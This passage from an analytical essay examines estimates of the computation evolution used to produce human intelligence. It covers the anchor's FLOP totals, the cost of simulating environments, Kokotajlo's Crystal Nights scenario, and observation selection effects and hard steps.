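| Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, and the limit rises with temperature | 2 |

Together these reductions lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil's figure is 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. With the full range of his corrections, the total could be from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

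The correction for inefficiency can be compared with real machines. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) gives a minimum of about 10^-19 joules for one operation on 32-bit numbers, and says that the latest Nvidia chips use about 10^-11, eight orders of magnitude more. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so if Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, it uses about 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP, much less than the chips. Erdil's corrections for erasures, inefficiency and temperature imply between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules per FLOP, so he in effect assumed that evolution computed about as efficiently as a human brain.

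### Brains and bodies as exchange rates

Ahuja and Schmidt made a similar assumption explicitly. They replaced the Landauer limit with the energy that a person uses per FLOP. The atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of all sunlight, and most of the rest never powers anything like computation. An average joule of sunlight therefore presumably powers less computation than a joule of food that a person eats, so converting all of Earth's energy to FLOP at the human rate should give an upper bound on the computation done by evolution.

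Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy per FLOP. One version bases the energy per FLOP on the brain's energy use alone. The other uses all the energy a person gets from food, about 100 watts, because the brain needs a body to run. The first gives an upper bound of 6 × 10^40 FLOP and the second gives 2 × 10^40. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10^41, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest that readers who accept the method use the lower one.

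These results do not follow from Earth's full energy supply. Over a billion years, 4 × 10^24 joules a year adds up to 4 × 10^33 joules. Dividing by 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP gives 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's rate, about three million times the published figure. The body's rate gives 4 × 10^46. The published 6 × 10^40 corresponds to an average power of about 40 gigawatts, but the brains of the eight billion people alive today use about 160 gigawatts. Ahuja and Schmidt must have made further large reductions or an error, and they do not explain which in their report.

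Ahuja and Schmidt also give best guesses well below these bounds, about 9 × 10^37 FLOP using the brain's rate and 2 × 10^37 using the body's. They posted the work as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked. Using exchange rates is sensible, but the published numbers are not a good reason to lower the estimate below Cotra's.

### How much the estimates agree

| Estimate | Inputs | Total FLOP | What it counts |
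|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as printed | 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s for one year | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 | neurons of all animals |
| The same, lower end recomputed | 10^25 neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 3 × 10^16 s | 3 × 10^41 | neurons of all animals |
| Cotra | 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 s | 10^41 | nervous systems, with nematodes as the average |
| Erdil | 4 × 10^24 J a year for 10^9 years, Landauer limit, four reductions | 10^45 | computation that Earth's energy could have paid for |
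| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | energy in the system ÷ a brain's energy per FLOP | 6 × 10^40 | energy converted at a brain's efficiency |
| The same, full energy supply | 4 × 10^33 J ÷ 2 × 10^-14 J | 2 × 10^47 | all absorbed sunlight at a brain's efficiency |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | energy in the system ÷ a body's energy per FLOP | 2 × 10^40 | energy converted at a body's efficiency |
| The same, full energy supply | 4 × 10^33 J ÷ 10^-13 J | 4 × 10^46 | all absorbed sunlight at a body's efficiency |

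Several of the totals are close to 10^41 FLOP, but they don't necessarily confirm one another. The agreement between Cotra and the recomputed figure from Shulman and Bostrom depends partly on the choice of neuron model. Both put the world's nervous systems at 10^25 FLOP/s. Cotra assumes 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, and the recomputed figure assumes 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. With Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neuron model, their total is 3 × 10^44 FLOP, and with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons it is above 10^47 FLOP.

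The number of operations per neuron varies by ten orders of magnitude, which makes it by far the largest uncertainty in the neuron counts. The number of nematodes varies by two orders of magnitude, and the choice between 600 million and a billion years changes the answer by less than a factor of two. The exchange rates have the same problem because they depend on the speed of the human brain. Ahuja and Schmidt report that the estimates of that speed in Joe Carlsmith's review run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If a brain does only 10^12 FLOP/s, each FLOP takes a thousand times more energy than assumed above, and the total at the brain's rate is a thousand times smaller.

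Cotra also drew on Carlsmith's review, so her estimate and the one from Ahuja and Schmidt are not independent. If brains do fewer operations than Carlsmith's central figures suggest, both estimates are probably too high.

Erdil's method starts from the energy reaching Earth, the quantity known most accurately, but it also depends on how much of that energy was used for computation. His total is also meant as an upper bound. We would expect it to exceed the estimates based on neuron counts whether the true figure was 10^35 or 10^44, so it doesn't confirm those estimates.

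Using all absorbed sunlight at a brain's efficiency would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so Cotra's neuron-based estimate of 10^41 FLOP implies that nervous systems used about one two-millionth of that energy. None of these estimates measures that share. Measuring the energy that animals' nervous systems use would be a better check on Cotra's figure than another conversion of the whole energy supply.

The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute, describing research on the thermodynamics of computation, states that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers, relative to the sunlight it receives. Cotra's figures imply the opposite. Her 10^25 FLOP/s, divided by the roughly 10^17 watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs, is about 10^8 FLOP per joule, and a chip that uses 10^-11 joules per FLOP is a thousand times more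 efficient. The two probably differ because the Santa Fe claim covers the chemical networks inside all living cells, while Cotra counts only neurons. Someone who thinks that evolution's search depended on that chemistry would need a much larger estimate than 10^41 FLOP.

10^41 FLOP is a reasonable baseline for the computation done by nervous systems alone, if a few operations per synapse per second capture what matters. The main risk is that this estimate is too low, because most alternative neuron models are more detailed.

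### What evolution spent and what engineers would need

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor often confuse the computation it took evolution to produce human intelligence with the compute people would need to produce it with a similar search on computers. Everything in the table above concerns evolution's computation, even where the calculation uses the compute needed to simulate a neuron.

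Rerunning evolution on computers could take more computation than evolution itself did, since simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP, on chips that use 10^-11 joules per operation, would take 10^34 joules, which is more than all the sunlight Earth absorbed in the billion years it covers. Even Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, or about 250,000 years of sunlight. The limit that Earth's energy supply puts on evolution's computation therefore does not apply to a rerun.

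The compute needed could also be much smaller, because engineers can choose what to select for and don't have to repeat evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good basis for choosing among them. Cotra expected 10^41 FLOP to be enough, mainly because existing systems had already done far better than evolution on some abilities. AlphaStar's training took about 10^23 FLOP, about as much as all the nervous systems in her estimate perform in a hundredth of a second. If training produced only as much ability per FLOP as evolution did, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, or two seconds of evolution.

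These comparisons are good evidence that some routes to general intelligence need less compute than evolution used. They are weaker evidence about the automated route, because AlphaStar and GPT-4 each learned with an architecture and a learning algorithm that people had already designed. The FLOP figures for their training do not include the work of finding those designs, which an AI-GA would have to do by search.

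## What raises and what lowers the evolution estimate

The physical world supplied the weather, soil and predators that animals responded to as they evolved. A computer that reran evolution would have to simulate some version of them, because a simulated neuron can do nothing useful without input. Sempere objects that Cotra's baseline of 10^41 FLOP leaves out this computation and covers only nervous systems. He gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, where the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the network.

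In the formula C = N × R × (L + E), the objection concerns E, the compute used by the environment, and it matters only if E is large compared with L. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's essay, suggested a rough scale. If the environment adds 10% to the compute, the difference is within the precision of the estimate. If it needs about as much compute as the brains, he finds that concerning. He would call a factor of ten a mistake and a factor of 10^10 a disaster.

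### How detailed the world has to be

Sempere gives two examples of simulated worlds. The video game Minecraft needs a computer with about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a supercomputer built for weather and climate prediction runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt turned examples like these into totals by imagining one machine running for all 10^16 seconds of animal evolution. A computer running Minecraft for that long would do 5 × 10^27 FLOP. For the atmosphere, they used an older supercomputer, the Earth Simulator, whose peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Sempere's weather supercomputer would do 6 × 10^32 FLOP. All three totals are less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41 FLOP.

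The Earth Simulator's total overestimates the compute needed to simulate weather in real time, because the machine ran faster than that. It simulated a day of weather in about 25 minutes, using 4 × 10^16 FLOP. That is about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, the same as Minecraft.

However, neither example comes close to a world in which animals could evolve. A Minecraft machine draws the game for one player, and a weather model contains no animals. A commenter under Sempere's essay asked how much detail a modest amount of compute would allow. The brains in Cotra's estimate use 10^25 FLOP/s, so an environment that used 4 × 10^24 would hardly change the total. That would provide about 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. The commenter thought that was probably enough for very detailed physics. Sempere was not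 sure that the world could be divided so neatly, since things move from one square to the next and the computers would have to simulate the boundaries.

The result also depends on whether the animals share their surroundings. At Cotra's population of 10^21 worms, each square would hold about 200 million of them, and each worm's share of that square's graphics card would be about 5,000 FLOP/s. Giving every worm its own card of 10^11 FLOP/s would take 10^48 FLOP, ten million times as much compute as the brains need. The commenter did not think the worms mattered much, and preferred to give a card to each human-sized creature. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for near-photorealistic graphics, would add about half as much compute as the brains need.

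| What the computers simulate, besides brains | FLOP/s | FLOP over 10^16 seconds | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-class machine | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | negligible |
| One atmosphere, at the Earth Simulator's peak speed | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | negligible |
| One card for each 10 by 10 metre square | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 | half |
| One card for each of 10^10 human-sized creatures | 5 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^40 | half |
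| One card for each of 10^21 worms | 10^32 | 10^48 | 10^7 times |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^44 | 10^60 | 10^19 times |

The last row comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose. Natural selection changes DNA, which is a molecule, so on this view a true upper bound has to include the chemistry. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the estimate assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, at 1 FLOP per atom per second. The factor of a million is a guess. The 1 FLOP is almost certainly too low, because a simulation has to calculate how atoms affect one another. Chemists' simulations also usually advance by about 10^-15 seconds at a time, so even one operation per atom at each step would bring the total to 10^75 FLOP.

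Shulman and Bostrom accept that simulating an environment with complete physical accuracy would be infeasible, but they doubt that the closest copy of nature would be the best environment for evolving intelligence. They also consider avoiding the simulation by giving the evolving minds robot bodies in the real world. No one would then have to compute the physics, but the robots would have to live in real time, so important steps in evolution might take millions of years to repeat.

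Cotra left out the compute needed to run the environment because, as she understood it, agents that play video games used about as much compute as the games, and the same games could still support larger and better agents. She also thought that abstract mathematical worlds might be rich enough to train very capable systems while needing almost no compute to run. One of Sempere's readers found the omission reasonable for her estimates based on ordinary neural networks but harder to justify for the evolution anchor. Another replied that a rerun of evolution might look more like playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

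Other animals cause much of the difficulty in an animal's life, and the brain total already includes their brains. A physically simple world can therefore still be demanding, as Go is when a program plays against copies of itself. So a separate simulated world for every worm looks unnecessary, and the environment seems more likely to add at most as much compute as the brains need than ten million times as much. But Go needs only a narrow set of skills, and nobody has shown that competition in a simple world leads to general intelligence.

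### Bodies and the space of possible brains

Jennifer Lin, in *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022), argues that a rerun of evolution would need bodies as well as an environment. The bodies would need senses and limbs so that a better brain leads to more offspring. Given the state of virtual reality, she did not expect this to hold up progress, but she thought the simulation might use a significant fraction of the total compute. She gave no figure. If each body needs about as much compute as one of the graphics cards above provides, the total compute for the bodies again depends mainly on how many animals there are.

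Bodies are also harder to separate from brains than these calculations imply. One of Sempere's readers pointed out that simple organisms solve fairly complex problems with cells that are not neurons, such as those of the immune system. If only neurons count as the agent, the environment has to include all these other cells, which makes it much more complicated than landscape and weather.

Lin's other requirement is that the outer loop's search space contain brains. Evolution's search space must have included the human brain, since evolution found it, but a programmer's might not. Lin points out that the brain has both forward and feedback connections, that its activity seems to follow more complicated rules than a standard neural network's, and that its architecture changes during life. If general intelligence depends on growing new connections while learning, an outer loop that can try only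 networks with fixed wiring will fail however much compute it has. Widening the search space reduces that risk, but most of the added designs will be useless.

Lin suggested working out the size of a space that includes the brains evolution tried, then calculating how much compute various search methods would need to find a human-like brain in it. An exhaustive search would give an upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt did not attempt this because they lacked the expertise, and Lin says we do not even know how to specify the space.

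The number of tests a search needs depends on whether partial progress raises the score, as well as on the number of possible designs. Suppose a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, which gives 2^100, or about 10^30, possible designs. If each correct choice improves the score on its own, an outer loop can change one choice at a time and find the best design in about 100 tests. If only the complete combination scores anything, the search needs about 5 × 10^29 tests on average.

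Evolution must have built on a good deal of partial progress. A human genome of 7.5 × 10^8 bytes has about 10^1,800,000,000 possible versions, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Evolution therefore tried practically none of the possible versions, and the compute needed to search them all would be too high an upper bound to be useful.

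The brain may have some special architecture outside the space of current algorithms, which an imitation of evolution would miss even with 10^44 FLOP. In a discussion of Lin's review, a commenter thought Lin considered this about 50% likely and Cotra 10%, and he called his own 5% generous. Lin agreed with this description and added that uncertainty about how much of this "special sauce" exists may dominate the whole debate about timing. All three percentages are intuitions. Unlike the environment, which adds to the compute required, this possibility limits the chance of success. Someone who agrees with Lin should give a 10^44 FLOP search at most a 50% chance of success, however much compute the environment needs.

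### What engineers could leave out

Natural selection favors traits that lead to more offspring, and intelligence is only one such trait. Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why natural selection was an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Large brains use energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before its ability to learn becomes useful. Species get stuck with designs that no small change improves. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar effects.

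Engineers could select for intelligence directly. In a simple model of breeding, the gain per generation is proportional to the correlation between the trait and the number of offspring. If that correlation was 0.1 for intelligence in nature, selecting equally strongly on intelligence alone would be ten times faster, and if it was 0.01, a hundred times faster. Engineers could also skip the generations in which intelligence brought no net advantage, since those contributed nothing towards it.

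Engineers could also leave out metabolism and immunity, but this would save compute only by improving selection. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP never included the chemistry of cells, so leaving it out of a simulation cannot lower the figure. In nature, parasites kill clever and stupid animals alike, and much selection goes into the contest between parasites and immune systems. Without parasites, survival would depend more on differences in brains. This saving is part of the gain from selecting for intelligence directly, so it should not be counted separately.

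Smaller populations might save much more. If a useful mutation occurs once in 10^12 births, a population of 10^21 worms produces it about a billion times in each generation, though a few times would be enough. A population of 10^12 would produce it about once per generation with a billion times less compute. But if some necessary mutation occurs only once in 10^20 births, the smaller population would take about 100 million generations to produce it, and the saving would largely disappear. How much an engineer can cut the population therefore depends on how rare the important mutations were, which nobody knows.

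Shorter and better-arranged tests could also lower the estimate. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a computer could judge an organism's competence with far fewer operations than the organism's brain performs in a natural lifespan. They suggest abstract environments that reward reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight, and a series of tests that gradually get harder. Even very simple organisms would then face some test that separates the better from the worse, which an IQ test could not do for bacteria.

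Shulman and Bostrom consider possible savings of 5, 10 and 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 5 orders from Cotra's baseline leaves 10^36 FLOP, enough for 10^12 human lifetimes of learning, and a saving of 10 leaves 10^31 FLOP, enough for ten million. A saving of 25 would leave 10^16 FLOP, about ten seconds of one human brain's computation. That is too little if the search has to include even one learner that needs a human lifetime of experience, since a saving of 17 orders already reduces the total to one lifetime. The largest saving makes sense only with the most compute-intensive neuron models. From Shulman and Bostrom's upper total of 3 × 10^51 FLOP, it would leave about 300 lifetimes.

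Clune predicts that abstracting the role of environments will save several orders of magnitude of compute. But the more compute such abstraction saves, the weaker the argument from evolution that the search would succeed. We know that natural selection on Earth produced human intelligence once, but we have no such evidence about puzzle worlds with a million inhabitants.

### Evidence that could narrow the range

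Sempere proposed finding the least detailed world that could produce intelligent life, then calculating the compute needed to simulate it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and about five on the second before giving up. They considered basing the level of detail on what human senses can perceive, but this would leave out unseen microorganisms that influenced human evolution. They also decided that a smaller world with fewer animals would defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor, which is to base the estimate on what evolution did rather than on speculation about what might work.

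That is a good reason not to call the result an upper bound. But someone who wants to build an AI-GA needs to know how much compute the reduced world would take. To help estimate this, researchers could run the same outer loop in worlds with different amounts of detail and test the resulting learners on unfamiliar tasks. If extra physical detail stopped improving the learners while the environment still used less compute than the agents, the high-compute rows at the bottom of the table would become less plausible. The calculation also requires measurements of how much compute generated worlds take to run.

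A second kind of evidence concerns gradients. Marius Hobbhahn, whose criticism Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that the evolution anchor deserves a probability of 3% instead of Cotra's 10%. In principle, the difference between the methods can be very large. Suppose a learning rule has d adjustable parameters. To find how each one affects the final score by trial, an outer loop can change them one at a time, which takes d + 1 training runs. Gradients give the same information for perhaps four runs' worth of compute. The gradient method is then cheaper by a factor of about d/4:

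| Parameters that the outer loop sets | Largest saving from gradients, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1,000, as in the learned rule OPEN | 250 times |
| 200,000, as in the learned rule LPG | 50,000 times |
| 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome | 2 × 10^8 times |

The last figure is larger than the gap of about 3 × 10^7 between Cotra's genome anchor and her evolution anchor. Gradients could therefore account for the whole gap if they worked as well on a genome-like design as they do in this calculation.

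Some considerations could lower the evolution estimate. Evolutionary methods change all the parameters at once and move in the rough average direction of the changes that worked, which is often good enough. If only a hundred parameters matter much, the others add little to the difficulty. Gradients also require every step of the calculation to be smooth. An animal's death and the addition of a layer to a network are abrupt, so an outer loop that relied on gradients would have to replace such events with something gradual.

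The measured comparisons do not show savings anywhere near d/4. Evolution often did better in the comparisons that Goldie and colleagues cite, but those involved small rules and mainly concern the quality of the final rule rather than the FLOP each method used to find it.

A more informative experiment would start both methods from the same point in the same search space and count the FLOP each needs to reach a given score, including failed runs. Repeating this with a thousand, a million and a billion parameters would show whether the advantage of gradients keeps growing. Researchers would need to compare total FLOP, not just time taken, because evolutionary methods are easy to run in parallel, with each candidate on its own machine.

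For the evolution estimate, the relevant comparison is between methods of searching for what the inner loop should be. The success of gradient descent in training ordinary networks does not settle that comparison, because there it sets the network's weights, which mostly corresponds to the inner loop.

### A search with 10^35 FLOP

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher who studies AI timelines, imagines what savings like these would make possible. ("OOM" stands for order of magnitude.) He supposes that in 2016 all computers become 10^12 times faster overnight, with memory to match, and asks what researchers could build by the end of 2020 with the ideas of the time. A project that would have used 10^23 FLOP, such as AlphaStar, could now use 10^35.

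One of his five answers is an evolutionary search named Crystal Nights after a short story. The researchers create a planet-sized virtual world with detailed physics, fill it with primitive creatures that have many kinds of bodies and minds, and let it run for up to a billion simulated years. Cotra estimates that this would take 10^41 FLOP, so they have to be a million times more efficient than evolution.

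*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* proposes several ways to lower the estimate. The search could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which Kokotajlo thinks would plausibly save at least one or two orders of magnitude of compute. Creatures could come back to life after dying or pass parts of their trained brains to their offspring, and large brains could need no extra food. The designers could raise the mutation rate and step in when a species gets stuck. They could also scatter monoliths around the world that give food to creatures that solve reasoning puzzles. Kokotajlo compares this with dog breeding, which is much faster than the evolution of wolves in the wild.

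Dog breeding supports the claim that selection can be faster, but breeders mostly worked with variation that wolves already had, so it is much weaker evidence that breeding could quickly produce abilities that no ancestor had. Kokotajlo gives a figure for only one of the individual savings, one or two orders of magnitude for a later start, so at least four of the six orders he needs depend on whether the reader finds his list persuasive.

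The simulated world would also have to be smaller than Earth, which he does not discuss. Simulating an Earth-sized planet with one graphics card for each 10 by 10 metre square would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s, not counting any brains. At that rate, 10^35 FLOP would run the simulation for about 600 years.

Starting with larger animals also helps with this problem. A mouse's brain runs at around 10^12 FLOP/s by Cotra's figures, so a two-year life takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The budget would cover about 1.6 × 10^15 such lives, or a billion mice for 1.6 million generations. A card of 10^11 FLOP/s for each mouse would add only 10% to this, whereas the same card uses ten million times as much compute as a worm's brain. But the designers would need to start with a learner as capable as a mouse, and they would have to design it by hand or spend compute on the search that produces it.

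*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* gives ranges for similar shortened histories. A run of 1,000 generations with 10,000 individuals takes 10^31 to 10^35 FLOP, one of 100,000 generations with a million individuals takes 10^35 to 10^39, and one of a million generations with a billion individuals takes 10^39 to 10^43. All three ranges work out to 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP per individual, so even an early mammal would need at least as much compute as a human lifetime of learning. If the brains were the size of a mouse's, the longest run would fit within Kokotajlo's compute budget.

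Kokotajlo gives a 90% probability that transformative AI would appear in his scenario, and says he would give 99% if he ignored other people's views and the chance of surprises. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo's figure covers all five projects, two of which are enormously enlarged versions of AlphaStar and GPT-3, which people designed, so someone could accept the 90% and still expect Crystal Nights to fail. He also says transformative AI might need some special mental structure that even the Crystal Nights search would be too small to find.

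One critic complained that the essay's numbers sound large but have no scale to judge them by. Another of the five projects involves 50,000 generations of artificial evolution, and the critic asked what those would achieve that 1,600 would not. Kokotajlo replied that he only meant to illustrate what so much compute looks like, and that his real argument rests on measured trends in how AI systems improve with scale. Those trends are evidence about larger versions of hand-designed networks, but they do not show how much a population of artificial animals improves with each generation, so the criticism still applies to Crystal Nights.

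Another reader objected that Kokotajlo had designed his projects to use the full 10^35 FLOP. The projects might persuade a sceptic that this amount is enough, but they give no reason to think that much less would be. The reply was that anyone who rules out the largest requirements should raise the probability of all the smaller ones. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know what determines the requirement, but an evolutionary search has a known structure, and running a small part of it may achieve very little. With 10^30 FLOP, for example, the billion mice would get through only 16 generations.

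## Whether one success on Earth shows how much search is needed

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the computation that nervous systems did on Earth, where evolution produced intelligent life. It leaves out any planets where evolution went on for as long without doing so. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether that happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, the figure Shulman and Bostrom use for their extreme case. This is an *observation selection effect*. Observers can exist only where certain things have happened, so finding that they happened is weak evidence about how likely they were.

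Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that sonar isn't that hard to evolve. The same inference fails for intelligence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however unlikely that was.

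The effect on the compute estimate could be very large. Suppose one run of animal evolution takes 10^41 FLOP and has a one-in-a-million chance of producing human-level intelligence. Engineers who start new runs until one succeeds will need a million runs on average, or 10^47 FLOP, and a million runs would have only a 63% chance of including a success. But if the inhabitants of the successful world added up the computation in their own past, they would get 10^41 FLOP.

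### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake in one of the rooms and then learn that its number is between 1 and 10.

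Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the observers in your *reference class*, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone has a number from 1 to 10, but after tails only one person in a hundred does. Learning your number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

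The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see the number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because a hundred times as many people would be in your position if the coin landed tails. Seeing the number cancels this advantage and makes the two equally likely.

Suppose intelligence evolves either on most planets with life (the easy hypothesis) or on one in 10^1000 (the hard hypothesis). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence doesn't favour either hypothesis, because on both of them every such being lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours the easy hypothesis by a factor of about 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies about 10^1000 times as many observers.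 If all the other evidence favoured the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the easy one would still be about 10^976 times as likely.

SIA favours easy evolution of intelligence only up to a point. If intelligence usually appeared soon after life did, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. If it were common and spread between stars, we would probably see signs of it. And if advanced civilisations can simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours, SIA gives those simulated people great weight. It then favours intelligence being common enough for civilisations to claim most of the resources for running simulations, but gives little support to its being more common than that. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

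Those orders of magnitude matter for compute. In a galaxy with a billion life-bearing planets, a success rate of one in a million would produce a thousand civilisations, perhaps enough to claim the galaxy. Intelligence would then be easy by the standards of this debate, but producing it through independent reruns of evolution would still take, on average, a million times the compute needed to simulate Earth's history once.

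SIA also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. Shulman calls the SIA case for easy evolution "almost an a priori argument", since it outweighs nearly any data. That seems a good reason not to base a compute budget on SIA.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are evidence of how easily evolution produces them. Suppose echolocation is found on either 1% or all of the planets with observers like us, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second a hundred times as likely as the first, because our existence doesn't depend on echolocation. The timing of events within our ancestry is also informative.

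### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and they have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

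Biologists call such independent development of the same ability *convergent evolution*. The selection effect guarantees only that the observers' own line of ancestors became clever, so the cleverness of other lines makes it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from that worm to an animal with complex learning and tool use. Most of the history that Cotra's estimate covers falls in this stretch.

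The worm itself may have been the unlikely step. It already had a nervous system, which according to Shulman and Bostrom evolved only once, and some hidden feature of it may have been unusually easy to build on. Eyes provide a similar example. They evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, and some share control genes such as PAX6, which were already present in their common ancestor. Someone who saw only the many kinds of eye would underestimate how much they depended on one earlier event.

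Crows, elephants and humans may also have all benefited from the same accident, if the asteroid impact 66 million years ago removed animals that had been keeping more intelligent competitors rare. Only the octopus would then be a largely separate case.

Convergence provides no direct evidence about the step from clever animals to people, because no other living species has reached human-level intelligence. The brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that don't extend that far, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence. But the absence of a second intelligent species is only weak evidence that the step is hard. Humans took over the role of dominant tool-user, and all other hominins are extinct. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets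 even where intelligence evolves easily.

### What the timing shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve, on average, than a planet remains habitable, which would make Earth a rare early success. Nobody knows the average time, but nothing in biology ties it to the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If intelligence usually took much less time, civilisations would mostly arise on young planets, but Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left.

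He attributed the delay to *hard steps*, which are events that the evolution of intelligence requires and that would each take, on average, a large part of the planet's habitable period or longer, even once their prerequisites were in place. The economist Robin Hanson compared them to locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about successful attempts, and in those the three hardest locks each take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours. A lock that takes a million years on average would also take about that long in a successful attempt, because any attempt in which it took more than an hour would have failed.

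The time a hard step took therefore reveals almost nothing about how hard it was, but the time left over does limit how many such steps there were. As long as success is unlikely, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore:

share finished by time t = (t/T)^n

For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion.

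| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson calculated 21% for seven steps, and Shulman considers 0 to 7 steps plausible. The upper limit depends on how long the planet stays habitable. Watson (2008) expects complex life to last about another billion years, close to the figure used here. If it lasted another 1.9 billion years, the share for seven steps would fall to 8%.

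The record is therefore evidence against the idea that human intelligence took hundreds of separate, unlikely steps in brain design. The same formula applies to the period since nervous systems appeared. If that was 600 million years ago and 1.1 billion years remain, the share is (0.6/1.7)^n, where n is the number of hard steps since then. The share is 35% for one step, 12% for two and 4% for three, so one step fits well and three would be somewhat surprising.

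However, a single step is enough to undermine the compute estimate, because there is no limit to how difficult it could be. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a kind of bad luck that can't be detected from the timing of evolution on Earth. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most early designs can't be extended to human level, and the first design to appear occupies every niche that a better one would need. Few planets would then evolve human-level intelligence, and the histories of those that did would look ordinary.

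How much a hard step in evolution matters depends on when it happened. The origin of life and the first complex cells may have taken enormous luck, but engineers can skip both. A hard step between apes and humans would matter much more, because it would probably involve the ability that engineers are searching for.

Shulman and Bostrom infer from the timing that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil goes further and argues that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years. Hard steps are about evenly spaced in Hanson's model, which would put the most recent one around 300 million years ago. If Erdil and Hanson are both right, the relevant abilities involved no hard step, and the compute estimate needs no correction for luck.

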